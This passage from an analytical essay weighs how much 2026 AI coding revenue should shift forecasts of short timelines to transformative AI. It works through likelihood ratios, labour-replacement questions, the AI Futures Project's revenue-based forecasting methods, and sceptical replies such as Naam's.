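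They also distinguish progress from diffusion, the spread of existing technology to more customers. If models stopped improving tomorrow, they say, revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while. Coding revenue could therefore rise for a year because of a past breakthrough, even if there is no sign of another.

However, a maturing product should grow more slowly as it gets bigger, and revenue growth has not been slowing from year to year. You and Bye calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic together tripled their run rate in 2024, more than quadrupled it in 2025 and multiplied it by another 3.5 by August 2026. The last figure uses a total for OpenAI that the press later found to be too high, but growth would still be about threefold without the excess.

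Forecasters in 2025 didn't expect coding to bring in so much money, which suggests that the slower view didn't make a coding boom obvious, even if the boom looks inevitable in hindsight. In FutureSearch's median forecast from May 2025, agents made up less than a tenth of OpenAI's revenue in mid-2027, while OpenAI expected about a fifth. FutureSearch's forecast included no AI software engineers. In October 2025, Anthropic's best case for 2026 was less than half the run rate it had reached by September 2026.

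This is the best defence of the claim that slower scenarios predict the boom less strongly, and it is partly right. A fair estimate of how likely the boom was in a slower world should be lower than the one that now seems natural. But people with short timelines also underestimated the revenue, though by less than people who expected slower progress. Second Thoughts' discussion quotes the AI Futures Project's summary of its own scenario, in which the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualized revenue in 2026. Anthropic passed that figure in early summer.

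Steve Newman, who writes Second Thoughts, goes further. He thinks the explosive and the slow, complicated views of AI progress don't differ much in their predictions until AI can match people at nearly everything. Lifland replied that plenty of evidence would separate the two before then, though it would need careful interpretation. Another commenter complained that *AI 2027* is really two stories, ordinary progress until early 2027 and then an enormous leap, and that getting the first right doesn't make the second any likelier. That is too strong, since a scenario that had gone wrong by 2026 would deserve less trust about 2027. But the complaint does explain why the scenario's accuracy so far is only modest evidence for the leap.

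### Replaced labour or a better tool?

FutureSearch described the agents in its sketch as replacement workers that could perform "entire jobs or major job functions with minimal human oversight", but on the same page it also says that agent revenue comes from "replacing or augmenting" workers. Claude Code easily meets the looser description, but it doesn't meet the stricter one when a programmer chooses the task and checks the result, because the programmer is then using it as a tool.

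The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, its threshold for replacement. This is an AI so capable that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI currently doubles the coding speed of engineers at the leading companies, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speedup of about 20 times.

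Estimates of the current speedup vary a lot. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems' abilities, measured a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times, but thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in the study. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average of 4 times, which may be too high because employees overrate their own tools. Even 4 times is far below 20, so by the scenario's own measure, customers in 2026 are paying for a tool.

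Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent, but software releases by only 30 percent. A study of 802 developers by He and colleagues found that the amount of their code accepted into projects' main versions roughly doubled.

The three numbers measure different stages of making software, and the effect is smallest at the last stage. If coding activity rose by 180 percent, to 2.8 times its earlier level, while the same programmers released 1.3 times as much software, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before. The true ratio is probably lower, because 180 percent is the largest effect, not the average. An agent that replaced a programmer would also have to decide what to build, review the code and get it to users, so releases should rise along with activity. The gap suggests people are still doing those tasks at roughly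 their old speed.

These measures all have weaknesses. An agent that splits one change into five increases the number of merged changes without adding value. A release can contain more than it used to, so a 30 percent increase in releases may understate the gain. Early users' output may also have been rising before they adopted agents, in which case a simple comparison would overstate the agents' effect.

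Even accurate measures of output wouldn't show whether companies buy coding agents to replace engineers or to help them produce more, because the same spending could serve either purpose. Ten engineers with an average American salary of $138,000 cost a company $1.38 million a year. If agents let them release 30 percent more software, and the extra is worth what it would cost to hire three more engineers, the company gains $414,000. It could pay $18,000 per engineer for the agents, as Anthropic's heaviest enterprise users do, and still gain $234,000 without dismissing anyone.

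The company could instead lay off two engineers and still produce slightly more than before. The supplier would then collect $144,000 instead of $180,000, even though its agents had replaced people.

Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* (July 2026) argues that AI had not yet significantly disrupted employment, and quotes a description of AI as "a tool that writes excellent code". This is weaker evidence against AI replacing labour than it seems, because a company can replace labour by not hiring. If it needs 30 percent more software and buys tokens instead of recruiting three people, nobody loses a job. Coding revenue is agent revenue in FutureSearch's loose sense, but little evidence suggests that much of it comes from agents that could work without a programmer.

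### How far the evidence should move a forecast

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. A ratio of 1 means the evidence favours neither. To update a belief, a forecaster multiplies her previous odds by the ratio.

The probabilities in the next table are invented. The forecaster starts with a 20 percent belief in short timelines, or odds of 1 to 4 (0.25).

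| Leading company's revenue in autumn 2026 | Probability if timelines are short | Probability if progress is slower | Likelihood ratio | Belief in short timelines afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little from agents of any kind | 20% | 55% | 0.36 | 8% |
| A lot from coding agents, little from others | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 24% |
| A lot from agents in many occupations | 30% | 5% | 6 | 60% |

For revenue that comes mainly from coding, the ratio is 50 divided by 40, or 1.25. Multiplying her prior odds of 0.25 by 1.25 gives odds of 0.3125, or a probability of 24 percent. That is a rise of four percentage points, which would hardly change anyone's plans. Agent revenue from many occupations would have tripled her belief, because she thought such revenue very unlikely unless timelines were short.

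How far her belief should move depends on whether she knows about the other occupations. If she has heard only that coding revenue is high, either of the last two rows could be true, so the ratio is 80 to 45, about 1.8, and her belief rises to 31 percent. When she learns that customer service and office agents bring in much less, it falls back to 24 percent. A headline about coding revenue can therefore seem like stronger evidence for short timelines than the whole revenue mix provides.

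The 40 percent chance of a coding boom in the table is an average over very different slower futures. Suppose that in half of them AI disappoints almost everywhere, and the chance of a coding boom is 10 percent. In the other half, coding comes first and other work follows much later, and the chance is 70 percent. A boom then changes the forecaster's beliefs as follows.

| Hypothesis | Belief before | Belief after a coding boom |
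|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | 20% | 24% |
| Slower, with coding first | 40% | 67% |
| AI disappoints almost everywhere | 40% | 10% |

The boom in coding revenue is strong evidence against the view that AI would disappoint. Most of the probability taken from that view should go to the view that coding comes first and transformative AI arrives more slowly, and only a little should go to short timelines. People can therefore agree that the sceptics of 2025 were badly wrong and still disagree about whether transformative AI is a few years away.

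Other inputs give other answers. Each row below changes one assumption in the first table and leaves the starting belief at 20 percent.

| Changed assumption | Likelihood ratio of a coding boom alone | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 24% |
| Slower progress makes it 70% likely | 0.71 | 15% |
| Slower progress makes it 15% likely | 3.3 | 45% |
| Short timelines make it 70% likely, and a broad boom only 10% likely | 1.75 | 30% |

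The result depends most on the probability that the coding boom would have happened under slower progress. Someone who thinks coding was almost bound to come first should become less confident in short timelines, because on short timelines she would have expected revenue from other occupations by now. Someone who takes the hindsight problem seriously and puts that probability at 15 percent should more than double her confidence in short timelines. The published forecasts of 2025 support a probability below 40 percent, though the arguments about testing and training support a higher one.

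The last row represents the defender who expects other occupations to follow only in 2027. For her, the lack of broad agent revenue in 2026 is not strong evidence against her view. But if that revenue had appeared, she would also have had to treat it as weaker evidence for her view, with a ratio of 2 instead of 6.

A forecaster's starting belief affects where they end up more than it affects the direction of the change. A likelihood ratio of 1.25 moves a forecaster from 5 percent to about 6 percent, or from 50 percent to about 56 percent.

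All of these ratios also assume that the forecaster didn't already know how well the models program. If she had already raised her belief in response to their test results, she has used some of the same evidence. From revenue she then learns only that businesses find the ability worth paying for, which is still useful because models can do well on tests and be of little use at work. In a reply to Lifland on Second Thoughts, Newman makes the related point that current revenue is extremely high for such a young technology but extremely low for one as capable as the benchmark scores imply. A forecaster who had taken the benchmarks at face value might therefore become less confident after seeing the same revenue.

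### How the AI Futures Project uses revenue

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the spring, the project mentioned revenue only as a possible way to help date the Automated Coder. A reply in the comments on the LessWrong copy, *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), suggested that revenue might work if AI coding revenue seemed likely to soon exceed the combined income of all software engineers.

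That proposal is unusual because it concerns revenue from coding alone. American software engineers earn about $229 billion a year by FutureSearch's estimate, and the middle estimate for Anthropic's coding revenue in September 2026 was $34 billion. At sixfold annual growth, Anthropic's coding revenue would pass that salary total in about 13 months. If it grew 4.5 percent a month, as Anthropic's total run rate did in August and September, it would take until 2030. The salary total isn't a very good threshold, since agents may cost far less than the salaries they replace.

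By August the project had made revenue one of three ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. The other two are the length of coding task that AI can complete and the speedup AI gives to engineers. For revenue, the method has three steps:

- It relates the leading developer's annualized revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which combines many test results into one score. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points.
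- It projects the score forward, allowing for changes in computing power and for AI that speeds up its own development.
- It estimates how much revenue the leading developer would have when the Automated Coder arrives, and reads off the date.

The ECI was rising by about 15 points a year, which would imply tenfold annual revenue growth. The forecasters expected growth to slow soon, and their median for the current rate was five- to sevenfold a year.

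The revenue extrapolation is weakest at its last step, because nobody knows how much revenue an Automated Coder would bring in. With sixfold annual growth, guessing $3 trillion instead of $300 billion moves the date by about 15 months. Extrapolating how much AI speeds up engineers has a clearer threshold. On Kokotajlo's figures, AI now makes an engineer twice as fast, an Automated Coder would make one 20 times as fast, and the added speed doubles every five months. The added speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19 times an engineer's normal speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and leads to spring 2028. The forecasters give this method the most weight, partly because its threshold is clearer.

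The revenue method uses the company's total revenue, without separating coding from chat. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* acknowledges that the method leaves out profit margins and the share of computing used to serve customers. The forecasters try to account for such factors when they choose a growth rate, but they don't mention the revenue mix. If OpenAI were the leading developer, a billion dollars of ChatGPT advertising revenue would bring the predicted date of the Automated Coder forward by as much as a billion dollars of Codex revenue. The predicted date would also change if the leading company changed how it counted cloud sales.

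Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave basically the same answer, and he became somewhat more confident as a result. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three separate teams, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods. They acknowledge in the update that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results first.

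The project also uses total revenue to grade *AI 2027*, so a company that earned the same total from chat subscriptions would have received the same revenue grade. In February 2026 it found that events were moving about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. Revenue and company valuations together scored 80 percent. Lifland later explained on Second Thoughts that this was an average in which valuations scored 44 percent, so revenue must have scored about 116 percent. By August the overall pace was 70 to 90 percent, and at 75 percent the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

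In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much closer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mostly for reasons other than revenue. They expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. This is an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50 percent.

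Their main reason was a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. The update's summary lists several ways to extrapolate from this and from Anthropic's internal records, none of which uses revenue. The forecasters no longer needed to infer a developer's internal use of AI from sales because they had direct evidence of it.

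In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He also thinks people should have changed their minds months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI described the pace of their own research.

### What Naam and other sceptics answer

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, could accept all the figures for coding revenue and still reject short timelines. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he agrees that AI already helps to improve itself and expects extremely fast progress by the standards of almost any other technology. But he calculates that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Below that strength, each improvement leads to a smaller one and the process dies down.

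Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam's reasons. OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. Each gain in ability also speeds up research by less than the one before, and faster progress needs exponentially more computing power and money. Naam also saw no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion. They think progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of it costs more than the last.

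METR's report came out after Naam's essay and directly challenges his last point. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration it saw in late 2025. Noahpinion points out that the report relies on Anthropic's own measure of ability and on data that outsiders can't see, so it is hard to know how much to believe. Even if METR is right, AI research could have sped up once and still run into diminishing returns.

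The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees with Naam about what AI research is like. He compares it to mathematics, where AI went from failing at addition to solving famous problems in three years, and argues that both fields reward extreme persistence on many fairly accessible problems. If he is right, AI's success at coding is better evidence of how it will do at AI research than at customer service or management, and the lack of agent revenue from other occupations is weaker evidence against short timelines.

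If faster progress requires exponentially more spending, as Naam argues, revenue also matters as a way to fund it. You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, which buys computing power, which produces better AI. Coding revenue can then bring transformative AI closer by funding research, even if it is poor evidence of how close transformative AI already is. The revenue mix affects this funding only through profit margins, since a dollar of profit from advertising buys as many chips as a dollar from a coding agent.
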